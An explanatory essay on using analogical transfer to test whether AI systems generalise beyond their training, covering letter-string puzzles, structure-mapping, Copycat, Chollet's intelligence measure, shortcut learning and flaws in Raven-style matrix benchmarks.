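# Analogical transfer as a test of whether AI systems generalise beyond their training

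## What is analogical transfer, and what lies beyond a system's training?

Analogical transfer is the use of a relation or rule learned in one domain to solve a problem in another domain that shares its structure. For example, a student might use their understanding of how pressure pushes water through a pipe to work out how voltage drives a current. Psychologists have studied transfer since about 1900, largely because teachers hope students will apply what they learn in school to other settings. Researchers in artificial intelligence became interested in it because a system can score well on questions that resemble its training examples without having learned anything more general. Some researchers think that applying a relation to unfamiliar material is better evidence of abstraction, meaning a representation that keeps the relations many cases share and drops their surface details.

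A small puzzle is enough to see what such a transfer involves. If the string *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? The usual answer is *pqrt*. The last letter of *abc* gave way to the next letter of the alphabet, so the last letter of *pqrs* should too. Now take an invented alphabet of eight symbols, in this order:

△ ○ ☆ □ ♣ ◇ ♥ ♠

If △ ○ ☆ changes to △ ○ □, then by the same reasoning □ ♣ ◇ ♥ changes to □ ♣ ◇ ♠.

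In going from letters to symbols, the solver can keep little more than the ideas of "the last item" and "the one that comes next in the order". Knowing the alphabet doesn't help, because the solver has to look up each symbol's successor in the list. The solver also has to apply "last" with care, since the last item was third in the example and is fourth in the problem.

Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) point out in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that a solver could also read the change from *abc* to *abd* as "replace the last letter with *d*". That rule turns *pqrs* into *pqrd* instead of *pqrt*, and nothing in the example excludes it. It seems a poor analogy because it carries over a particular letter rather than a relation between letters, as *pqrt* does.

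### Structure-mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, based a theory of analogy on that difference. In Gentner's notation, an attribute is a statement about one thing, such as YELLOW(sun), and a relation is a statement about two or more, such as REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as when the sun's attraction of a planet CAUSES the planet to revolve around it. The source (Gentner calls it the "base") is the domain that supplies the knowledge, and the target is the domain to which someone applies it.

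Gentner's main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The listener then carries over relations between the objects, so REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus), but not attributes such as the sun's yellow colour.

That still leaves too many relations. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet. The two statements have exactly the same form, yet people carry over the first and ignore the second. Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to an interconnected system over relations that stand alone. Mass belongs to such a system. Write F for the force between sun and planet, R for their distance, G for the gravitational constant, and m and a for the mass and acceleration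 of each body:

F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R² = m(planet) · a(planet) = m(sun) · a(sun)

The same force acts on the sun and the planet, so the lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. If the masses were reversed, the sun would go round the planet. The equations for the atom have the same form, except that electric charges replace the masses in the force term, so "more massive than" still helps explain which body orbits the other. Temperature appears in neither set of equations, so "hotter than" is irrelevant to the atom's motion. Gentner adds that a listener doesn't need to know the equations for the analogy to work, only to have some sense that force, mass and motion are related.

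These rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their content, as Gentner intended. Suppose someone explains heat loss from a house in winter by saying that heat is like water. The listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid, and that puncturing the vessel causes water to flow out. Both facts have counterparts in the house, but only the second contains a CAUSE relation linking its parts, so the principle selects it. The listener learns that heat escapes through holes without having to know beforehand which facts about heat are important.

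### The stages of an analogy

Mapping comes in the middle of a longer process. The reasoner first retrieves a source from memory. Someone thinking about a planet and its sun, for instance, might recall an electron and its nucleus, or a satellite and the Earth. After mapping the source to the target, the reasoner makes an inference by copying over a statement that the target so far lacks, as a guess about the target. The reasoner may then keep the shared schema for later cases. Here, the schema is the general idea of a central-force system, with no particular bodies in it.

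Accounts differ in how they divide up analogical transfer. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, counts inference and schema abstraction as parts of mapping. She adds an evaluation stage because a well-formed analogy can still yield a false conclusion. For example, comparing an atom to the solar system can lead to the false conclusion that electrons travel in elliptical orbits, as planets do. Petersen and colleagues list five processes and stress that these overlap and need not run in order.

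Letter-string puzzles test only part of analogical transfer. The source, *abc* to *abd*, is shown beside the target, so the solver never has to retrieve it. People most often fail at retrieval, unless the two cases look alike. One correct answer also doesn't show whether the solver kept a schema. A good score on these puzzles is therefore evidence about mapping and inference, but almost none about retrieval or schema retention.

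### Copycat

The letter strings come from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Melanie Mitchell spent six years working with him on a program called Copycat, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. They deliberately chose a toy domain. Letters come in an order, form groups and can change, so they provided objects, relations and events with almost no background knowledge to program in.

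Part of the motive was a disagreement with structure-mapping. Other researchers had turned Gentner's theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds the best match between two sets of logical statements. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Lovett and colleagues used it as one component of a system that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard set of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver picks the missing picture in a patterned grid. But people had first cut the images into objects, and the programmers had supplied the list of attributes and relations to look for. Mitchell objects that much of the work of making an analogy is finding the right description. Whether "bridge" should be an object, an attribute of the Golden Gate, or a relation between San Francisco and Marin County depends on what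 it will be compared with. Mitchell is a party to this dispute, the engine's developers have published replies, and some versions of their program can revise a description after a poor match. Still, the point seems right for the letter strings, where most of the insight is in seeing how to group the letters. If *abc* again changes to *abd* and the solver must change *ppqqrrss* in the same way, one who reads a letter at a time gets *ppqqrrst*, while one who sees four pairs gets *ppqqrrtt*.

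Hofstadter calls this conceptual slippage, where a concept in one situation becomes a related concept in the other. In *ppqqrrss*, "letter" slips to "group of letters". In *srqp*, which runs backwards, "successor" can slip to "predecessor", giving *srqo*.

Copycat implements slippage with a network of concepts, and the distances between these concepts change during a run. Many small pieces of code build and destroy tentative groupings and correspondences in a shared workspace. When they find, say, a group of identical letters, the concept "group" becomes active and prompts a search for more groups. A variable called temperature tracks how well the current structures fit together. When the fit is poor, the temperature is high and the program acts more randomly. As a coherent reading forms, the temperature drops and the program settles on it.

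Mitchell notes that she and Hofstadter wrote Copycat's concept network by hand and that the program learned no new concepts. It presumably couldn't solve problems that use △ ○ ☆ until someone added those symbols. In a way, this makes Copycat easy to interpret, because anyone can read the list of concepts it started with, whereas systems that learn from data have no such list.

### Near and far

Going from *abc* to *pqrs* feels like a shorter step than going from the solar system to the atom. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between domains that look alike, from far transfer, between domains that share only abstract relations. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic repairing a new model of car whose engine resembles the older ones, and far transfer with a chess player applying "control the centre" to politics. In Gentner's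 slightly more precise terms, a comparison moves gradually from literal similarity to analogy as the two domains share fewer attributes but still share relations.

There is no exact measure of how far a transfer reaches, though. Perkins and Salomon call near and far intuitive notions. For example, the Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. Researchers rewrote it as a story about three extraterrestrial monsters passing crystal globes, with logically equivalent rules. The structure is nearly identical but the trappings are entirely different, and Perkins and Salomon leave open whether carrying a strategy from one version to the other is near or far transfer. The symbol alphabet is hard to classify for the same reason.

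Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, thought that a century of argument over whether far transfer happens had made little progress because people were comparing transfers that were far in different respects. They proposed nine dimensions, three for the content of what someone transfers and six for the context. The last column of the table applies them to a person who goes from *abc* to the symbols in one sitting.

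| Dimension | What can vary | From *abc* to the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed routine, or a general principle | A fairly general relation |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy, or choice of approach | Accuracy |
| Memory demands | Whether the learner must recall what to use, or only use it | Low |
| Knowledge domain | The subject matter | Changes |
| Physical context | The place | Same |
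| Temporal context | The time elapsed | Same |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as schoolwork or play | Same |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Same |
| Modality | Written, spoken, hands-on | Same |

By this measure, the symbol puzzle is nearer transfer than it looks, because it changes only one of the six context dimensions. Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided, and a single transfer score for a machine would probably be no better. Some of the rows, such as physical context, have no obvious meaning for a language model.

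### The training distribution and three kinds of novelty

Near and far describe the distance between a source and a target. For a system that learns from data, the distance between the test and its training data also matters. The training distribution is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which the training data are drawn. In a held-out test, the developers set some items aside before training and score the system on them. These items are new to the system, but they usually come from the same distribution as the training data.

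Most of the mathematics of machine learning concerns this situation. Under a typical guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, the system's error on fresh examples from the same distribution is at most ε, and a larger sample allows smaller values of both. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, observe that no such guarantee exists in general when the test data come from a different distribution, and that the theory is less developed for analogy than for learning a category from examples. Researchers therefore mostly have to find out by experiment whether a system transfers.

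"New" can mean several things in such an experiment. Imagine a system trained on thousands of letter-string puzzles.

- **A new item of a known kind.** The system gets *fghi*, having trained on many other runs of letters. Ordinary held-out tests mostly measure this.
- **A new combination of known parts.** Training included doubled letters (*ppqqrrss*) and backward runs (*srqp*), but never both together, and the system now gets *ssrrqqpp*.
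- **A new domain.** The system gets □ ♣ ◇ ♥. Neither the objects nor their order appeared in training, and only the relations carry over.

Mitchell describes an experiment in which this distinction affected scores. Barrett and colleagues generated over a million puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, each built from one to four triples of a relation, a type of object and an attribute. When training and test puzzles could use any triples, their best neural network chose the right answer out of eight 63% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. It did notably worse when the test puzzles kept the same format but used triples or attribute values excluded from training. These were small networks from 2018, so the result can't be used to predict how today's models would score, but it shows that a single accuracy figure may not distinguish performance on new items from performance on new combinations.

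The two distances can also differ. The comparison of atom and solar system is clearly far transfer, but it appears in so many textbooks that a language model can complete it from memory without transferring anything. The *abc* puzzle has been in print since the 1980s, and Quanta Magazine published the *pqrs* version in 2021, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web very probably includes it. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check. Invented alphabets are useful largely for this reason, since an existing model can't have been trained on an order that was only just made up. This protection weakens as more puzzles with shuffled and invented alphabets circulate, because a model may then have been trained on many puzzles of the same kind, even if the particular alphabet is new.

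## Why would transfer reveal abstraction when accuracy does not?

Most of the case for testing transfer comes from two works. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can get one in other ways. Mitchell argues that accuracy on a single set of test problems can mislead, and that abstraction means extending a concept to new situations. A person who knows what a bridge is can make sense of the bridge of a nose or the bridge of a song. Neither author sets the argument out in steps, but together they come to roughly this:

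1. A system's score on a task depends on the knowledge its developers built in, the data it trained on, and how well it generalises from both.
2. Enough built-in knowledge or enough training data can produce a high score with almost no generalisation.
3. So a high score on familiar kinds of item doesn't show that the system generalises.
4. Having an abstraction means, at least in part, being able to apply it to situations unlike the ones it came from.
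5. If neither the developers nor the training data prepared a system for a target domain, then knowledge specific to that domain can't explain a high score there.
6. So a high score in such a domain is evidence of abstraction, and better evidence than a high score on familiar items.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the hardest to check for any particular test. The conclusion applies only when a system succeeds. Inferring a lack of abstraction from a low score would require the further premise that nothing else caused the failure.

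### Buying skill

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with data, and gives the example of a program that plays a video game using a huge table of situations, each paired with a good action. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies the action. It generalises slightly, since two nearly identical situations get the same action, but that ability is fixed. More data from the game will improve its play without making it any more able to handle a different game.

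Developers can also make a system skilled by building in knowledge. Many researchers in the 1970s expected a computer to need planning, learning and other general abilities to play chess at the highest level, because people need them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and Chollet notes that neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have used some general ability to learn it, but we can't infer the same about a program whose developers may have supplied the knowledge.

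OpenAI Five gained its skill at the video game Dota 2 from training on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet suggests that a better test would measure how quickly such a system masters characters it has never played, since a strong human player can often do well with a new one at the first attempt.

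More recent evidence for premise 3 comes from language models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse, so the gains in mathematics did not predict the changes elsewhere.

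### Degrees of generalisation, and new to whom

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution, as when an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs tells them apart in new ones. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers couldn't foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, which is close to what psychologists call far transfer. In 2019, before today's language models, Chollet thought that only humans and perhaps some other animals had reached the third degree, and that arguably no AI system had reached the second.

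An ordinary held-out test measures local generalisation, and the look-up program would pass one.

An item can also be new to a system without being new to its developers. Suppose an engineer learns that a test will use invented alphabets, and writes a routine that finds a symbol in a list and returns the next one. The program has never encountered △ ○ ☆, but it will solve the puzzle because the engineer has already done the abstracting. Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Its developer, Evans, had worked out the abstract form of the problems and coded the solution. Developers of a system that learns can do much the same by generating millions of training puzzles in the format of the test. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and calls success on them "developer-aware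 generalisation".

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He gives a formula for it over a chosen range of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback the system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time scores lower than one that always does.

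The main idea is in the fraction, which uses a measure called algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has y as an input, so it is close to zero if y already contains everything needed. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, B the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations, and M the system before training. Then:

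- **Priors, P = [H(S) − H(S | M)] / H(S).** This is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task barely counts.
- **Experience, E = Σ [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, dₜ)] / H(S).** Mₜ is the system at step t of training and dₜ is the data that arrives at that step. E counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so repeating a lesson that the system has already absorbed adds nothing.
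- **Generalisation difficulty, GD = H(S | B, M) / H(S).** This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and a program that is perfect on the training data.

Chollet uses three points on a line to show how a program can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on a new point. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if x is greater than 0", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right.

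Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had the same priors but needed experience of 0.5, which gives 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this task. If the shortest program that performs perfectly in training also solves the test, generalisation difficulty is zero, so even high accuracy on these familiar items adds nothing to the total.

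Nobody can calculate I for a real system, though. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) points out that no program can compute H for every string, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

Gurevich also shows that generalisation difficulty depends heavily on the programming language used to measure length. Suppose the fraction is 1 / 100, or 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both lengths, the fraction for the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. Researchers could agree on a language in advance, as Gurevich allows, but the measured difficulty would still depend on their choice.

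Chollet accepts that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also didn't measure the generalisation difficulty of ARC, the set of grid puzzles he published with the paper, but hoped to estimate it later from how hard people find each puzzle. Without the formula, "experience" has only its everyday meaning. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that such words can mean different things for people and machines, as "memory" does.

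The remaining advice on designing tests is useful. It is to choose tasks for which fitting the training data isn't enough, keep them from the developers, and limit practice. Gurevich doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. This doubt seems right, but it doesn't undermine the argument for transfer, which assumes only that skill can have sources other than generalisation.

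### A worked example

Numbers, even invented ones, make premises 3 and 6 easier to assess. Suppose a system gets 90% of letter-string puzzles right. It may have the rule "replace the last item with its successor", in which case it also gets 90% right with symbols, or it may use a shortcut that depends on something about letters, in which case it gets 20% right with symbols.

Letter puzzles can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under both. Even a thousand puzzles would leave the odds unchanged.

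Each correct answer on a symbol puzzle multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8. If the system gets eight out of ten, the combined effect is

4.5⁸ × (1/8)² ≈ 168,151 / 64 ≈ 2,600

to 1 in favour of the rule. Someone who had thought the rule unlikely, at 100 to 1 against, should now think it likely, at 26 to 1 on. Six out of ten would favour the rule by only 2 to 1, and five out of ten would favour the shortcut by about 18 to 1.

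The result depends heavily on how badly the shortcut does in the new domain. If it would get 60% of the symbol puzzles right instead of 20%, a score of eight out of ten favours the rule by only 1.6 to 1. This is a good reason to prefer far targets to near ones, since a shortcut is less likely to work in a distant domain. The calculation also treats the ten puzzles as independent. If they are so alike that one lucky trick solves them all, they provide little more evidence than a single puzzle.

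*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) finds something like this pattern when it compares models that split a problem into subproblems with models that write out a single chain of reasoning. Given enough data, the single-chain models catch up on problems from the training domain, but the models that split problems still do better outside it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies the same logic to programming, with mainstream languages as the familiar items and esoteric languages, which programmers rarely use for real work, as the transfer items.

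Such a test supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that the system has this rule and can use it in this domain. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed two families of language model, OLMo2 and OPT, through fine-tuning and scored them on several test sets from outside the training distribution. After allowing for performance on the training domain, they found no consistent relation between a model's results on one outside test and on another. Mitchell recommends testing across several domains and varying the concept within each, for example by using longer strings.

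### Two other explanations

There are other possibilities besides the rule and the shortcut. The training data may already have covered the target domain, or the system may have a sound rule but lack another skill that the test requires. The table adds both possibilities, again with invented figures, and shows which further test would tell them apart.

| Explanation | Letters | Symbols | A domain invented after training | Symbols, with the other skill supplied |
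|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses a shortcut | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Training covered symbols | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Has the rule but lacks another skill | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |

A system trained on thousands of symbol puzzles may have learned one trick for letters and another for symbols, with no rule common to both. It would still probably get eight out of ten, so that score gives no reason to prefer a shared rule over coverage in training as the explanation. The natural next step is to test the system on a domain that didn't exist when its training ended. Researchers with enough access could also search the training data, or train a similar model without any symbol puzzles and compare the two.

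Sometimes a model's output shows that its training data covered the test. Language models receive ARC's grids as arrays of digits, each standing for a colour by convention. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched digits to colours in its reasoning, as in "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although their prompts mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They take this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, but they couldn't tell how much the material helped or whether Google had included it intentionally. *PotARCin* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were also trained on ARC's public training puzzles. Developers are allowed to use those puzzles, but a model trained on them is no longer new to the domain.

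The missing skill, by contrast, makes a failure look worse than it is. If the system gets only two symbol puzzles out of ten, that score is about 830,000 times as likely if it uses the shortcut as if it has the rule and can apply it unhampered. But a system that has the rule and keeps losing its place in the list of symbols might also get two out of ten. Counting positions is then an auxiliary demand, a skill that the test requires but isn't meant to measure. Researchers have argued about this problem in tests that use invented alphabets.

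A tester can check this explanation by testing the other skill alone. Suppose the system applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, but also has to look up a successor, and fails whenever the look-up fails. For the look-up to account for a score of 20%, the system would have to get it right only about 22% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.2. If it can name the symbol after ♥ or ◇ 95% of the time, the explanation predicts a score of about 86%, far above the observed 20%. Alternatively, the tester can write each symbol's successor next to it and see whether the score recovers, as long as the help doesn't also reveal the rule.

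In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this kind of worry in 2024 about models' poor results on ARC. He suggested that a person would struggle too if the grids came as strings of digits. Chollet replied that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them, so it had no trouble reading the grids. This is a sensible check, because the fine-tuning supplies the rule but the model still has to read the grid. It's not quite conclusive, though, since the fine-tuning may also have taught the model to read grids better.

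### Could training simply cover everything?

Patel also raised the more basic objection that language models are trained on so much data that few tasks may fall outside it. If the training distribution covers everything, the model can do everything, and it's unclear why anyone should care whether it could handle a task outside that distribution.

Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no training set can contain every situation a system will meet. He conceded that if life were a static distribution, brute force could cover the possible situations without intelligence, and that many jobs may be static enough to automate this way. This seems to settle less than either of them wanted, because whether a system needs to transfer depends on how much its work changes, which differs from job to job. Premise 3 still holds in any case, because when a system succeeds through coverage, its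 score doesn't show whether it has an abstraction.

A stronger version of the objection is that broad training *produces* the ability to generalise. Patel's example was Gemini 1.5. Google gave it a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it could then translate into that language. Chollet assumed that the model had found a template in its training data and reused it. Perhaps it had, but if every success counts as reusing a template, no result could count against him. His claim is testable only if someone specifies in advance which tasks no stored template would fit.

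Chollet also described language models as interpolating between things they have stored, but interpolation in the usual geometric sense can't distinguish easy generalisation from hard. In that sense, a system interpolates when a new point lies within the region that its training points enclose. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions this almost never happens, even for ordinary test items. By that standard, nearly everything these models do is extrapolation.

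The evidence on broad training is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, adding programming problems to the mathematics problems improved the model's programming but didn't help in every area. By January 2026, however, Chollet and colleagues had moved closer to Patel's view. They wrote that reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, provided the underlying model has a grounding in the broader domain. They still thought the models' performance depended on how much of a domain the training had covered, in a way that human reasoning doesn't.

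### Is there a fact about what counts as the same?

The argument assumes that a transfer item has one right answer. But a system that answers *pqrd* instead of *pqrt* by applying the rule "replace the last letter with *d*" has arguably also transferred a rule, though not the one the tester wanted.

Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so adding examples can't single out one. Adding "*ijk* changes to *ijl*" excludes the rule about *d*, but not "use the next letter, unless the string begins with *p*". We can't simply choose the shortest rule either, because which rule is shortest depends on the language used to write it, as Gurevich argued about programming languages. The usual rule is short in a language with a built-in command for "successor", but "write *d*" may well be shorter in a language without one.

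Chollet argues that there is no neutral standard and that tests don't need one. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A learner can do better than chance on some problems only by making assumptions that suit those problems, and this applies to people too. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence should openly take human assumptions as its frame of reference. He built ARC around assumptions that children seem to have very early, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

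This is a reasonable reply, but it changes what the test measures. A high score on *pqrt*-type items is evidence that a system has the abstraction people would use, and a low score may mean it has a different one. Testers can reduce the problem by checking that most people agree on the answer, or by allowing more than one attempt. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each ARC puzzle, partly because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous. Testers can also examine the wrong answers for a pattern. A system that copies the literal change would answer *pqrd*, and in the symbol alphabet, where △ ○ ☆ changes to △ ○ □, it would turn □ ♣ ◇ ♥ into □ ♣ ◇ □. It would get both items wrong, but its errors would follow a rule, unlike those of a system that was guessing.

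## How can a system pass a test on unseen items without the abstraction?

A system can score well by relying on any feature that happens to accompany the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so this was enough for reasonably good predictions.

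Animals find shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to get through a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

### Why more held-out items don't help

In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and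 position, its accuracy fell to chance.

More held-out pictures couldn't have revealed this, for the same reason that more letter puzzles couldn't tell the rule from the shortcut in the earlier example. Let r be the intended rule, s the shortcut and D the training distribution, and let d be the probability that the two rules disagree about an item x drawn from D:

d = P( r(x) ≠ s(x) )

The accuracies of r and s on D can differ by at most d. If position always goes with shape, then d = 0. Even if one picture in a thousand breaks the pattern, a test of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it contains one or two, the shortcut loses only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

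Collecting more data from the same places doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large collections of photographs mostly show cows on grass, so a classifier can learn to look for grass. The shortcut a system learns also depends on its design. They point out that a convolutional network couldn't have learned the position rule for stars and moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. A tester therefore can't work out from the data alone which shortcut to look for.

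### Matrix puzzles with parts left out

One solution is to decide in advance how the test will differ from the training data. Barrett, Hill and colleagues at Google's DeepMind did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), using the Raven-style matrices that Mitchell describes. They built each puzzle from triples of a relation, an object type and an attribute. In [progression, shape, colour], for example, the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. The five relations, two object types (shapes and lines) and five attributes give 29 usable triples.

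The dataset has eight versions, each with 1.2 million training puzzles. In seven of them, the training puzzles lack something that the test puzzles require. In the extrapolation version, for instance, the training puzzles use only colours and sizes from the lower half of their range, and the test puzzles use those from the upper half. In another version, no training puzzle has a rule about the colour of shapes, though some have rules about the colour of lines or the size of shapes.

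For each version, the researchers measured accuracy both on held-out puzzles like those in training and on the test puzzles. The table shows both results for their best network. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

| Version | What is new in the test puzzles | Held-out puzzles like training | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes between those in training | 79.0% | 64.4% |
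| Held-out pairs of triples | Familiar triples, newly paired | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Held-out triples | New triples made of familiar parts | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Held-out shape-colour | Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes beyond those in training | 69.3% | 17.2% |

Barrett and colleagues caution that the test puzzles in one version may be harder than those in another, so the useful comparison is within each row. The drop is large in most rows, and in the shape-colour version the network did no better than guessing.

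They then trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. This raised accuracy on new pairs of triples from 41.9% to 56.3%. In the extrapolation version, it raised accuracy on the held-out puzzles from 69.3% to 93.6%, but accuracy on the test puzzles fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. Anyone who looked only at the held-out score would have thought the network had nearly mastered the task.

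Some of these failures may not come from a lack of abstraction. Barrett and colleagues suggest that in the extrapolation version the network may have failed to perceive colours and sizes outside the range it knew, in which case the test imposed an auxiliary demand. The shape-colour failure may have a different cause. In many training puzzles, attributes that no rule governed varied at random as a distraction. Shape colour was only ever a distraction in that version's training puzzles, so the network may have learned to ignore it.

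People also come to such puzzles with far more experience than the networks do. In a plain-language account also titled *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out that a person may have learned about progressions from watching plants grow or a bank balance earn interest. The networks had only the puzzles to learn from. In informal trials, people with a lot of practice could get more than 80% right, but newcomers often couldn't answer all the questions.

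Later networks improved greatly on the ordinary test but much less on the others. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) compares ten earlier networks with its own. The best of them scored 98.2% in the neutral version but only 20.4% in extrapolation. The paper's own network, designed to focus on relations between objects, had the highest extrapolation score, 39.3%. No network scored above 16.9% on held-out shape-colour. Unlike language models, all of these networks were trained only on matrix puzzles.

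### RAVEN's answer choices

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, another large set of generated matrices, with more varied layouts. Its answer choices had a flaw, which the survey *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) explains in detail.

The program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. There was a good reason for this. A solver who overlooked any of the puzzle's rules would be left with several candidates and would have to guess. But suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. The seven wrong answers might then be:

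- a large black square, a large black circle and a large black hexagon
- a small black triangle and a medium black triangle
- a large white triangle and a large grey triangle

Of the eight answer choices, five are triangles, six are large and six are black. A system can find the right answer by picking the choice with the most common shape, size and colour, without using the puzzle itself.

Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues separately pointed this out in 2021. Networks that received only the answer choices got from just over 70% to over 90% right, and some did better that way than with the whole puzzle. Both groups kept the grids and rebuilt the choices. Hu and colleagues picked three attributes, chose one alternative value for each, and used all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the right answer is a large triangle and the alternative values are square, small and white, four choices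 are triangles and four are squares, four are large and four are small, and so on, so no value is the most common. Benny and colleagues started with the right answer and made each new choice by changing one attribute of an existing choice picked at random. When researchers retrained two networks on the rebuilt choices alone, accuracy fell below 20%. According to the survey, the second method still leaves a faint clue, because the right answer tends to resemble more of the other choices than a wrong answer does.

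In 2018, Barrett and colleagues had already run the check that exposed the flaw. They trained a network on only the answer choices from their own test, and it got 22.4% in the neutral version, somewhat above chance. Even so, developers published their networks without knowing that the networks exploited biases in answer choices, according to Spratley, Ehinger and Miller in *Unicode Analogies*, which introduces matrix puzzles made from the characters of the world's writing systems.

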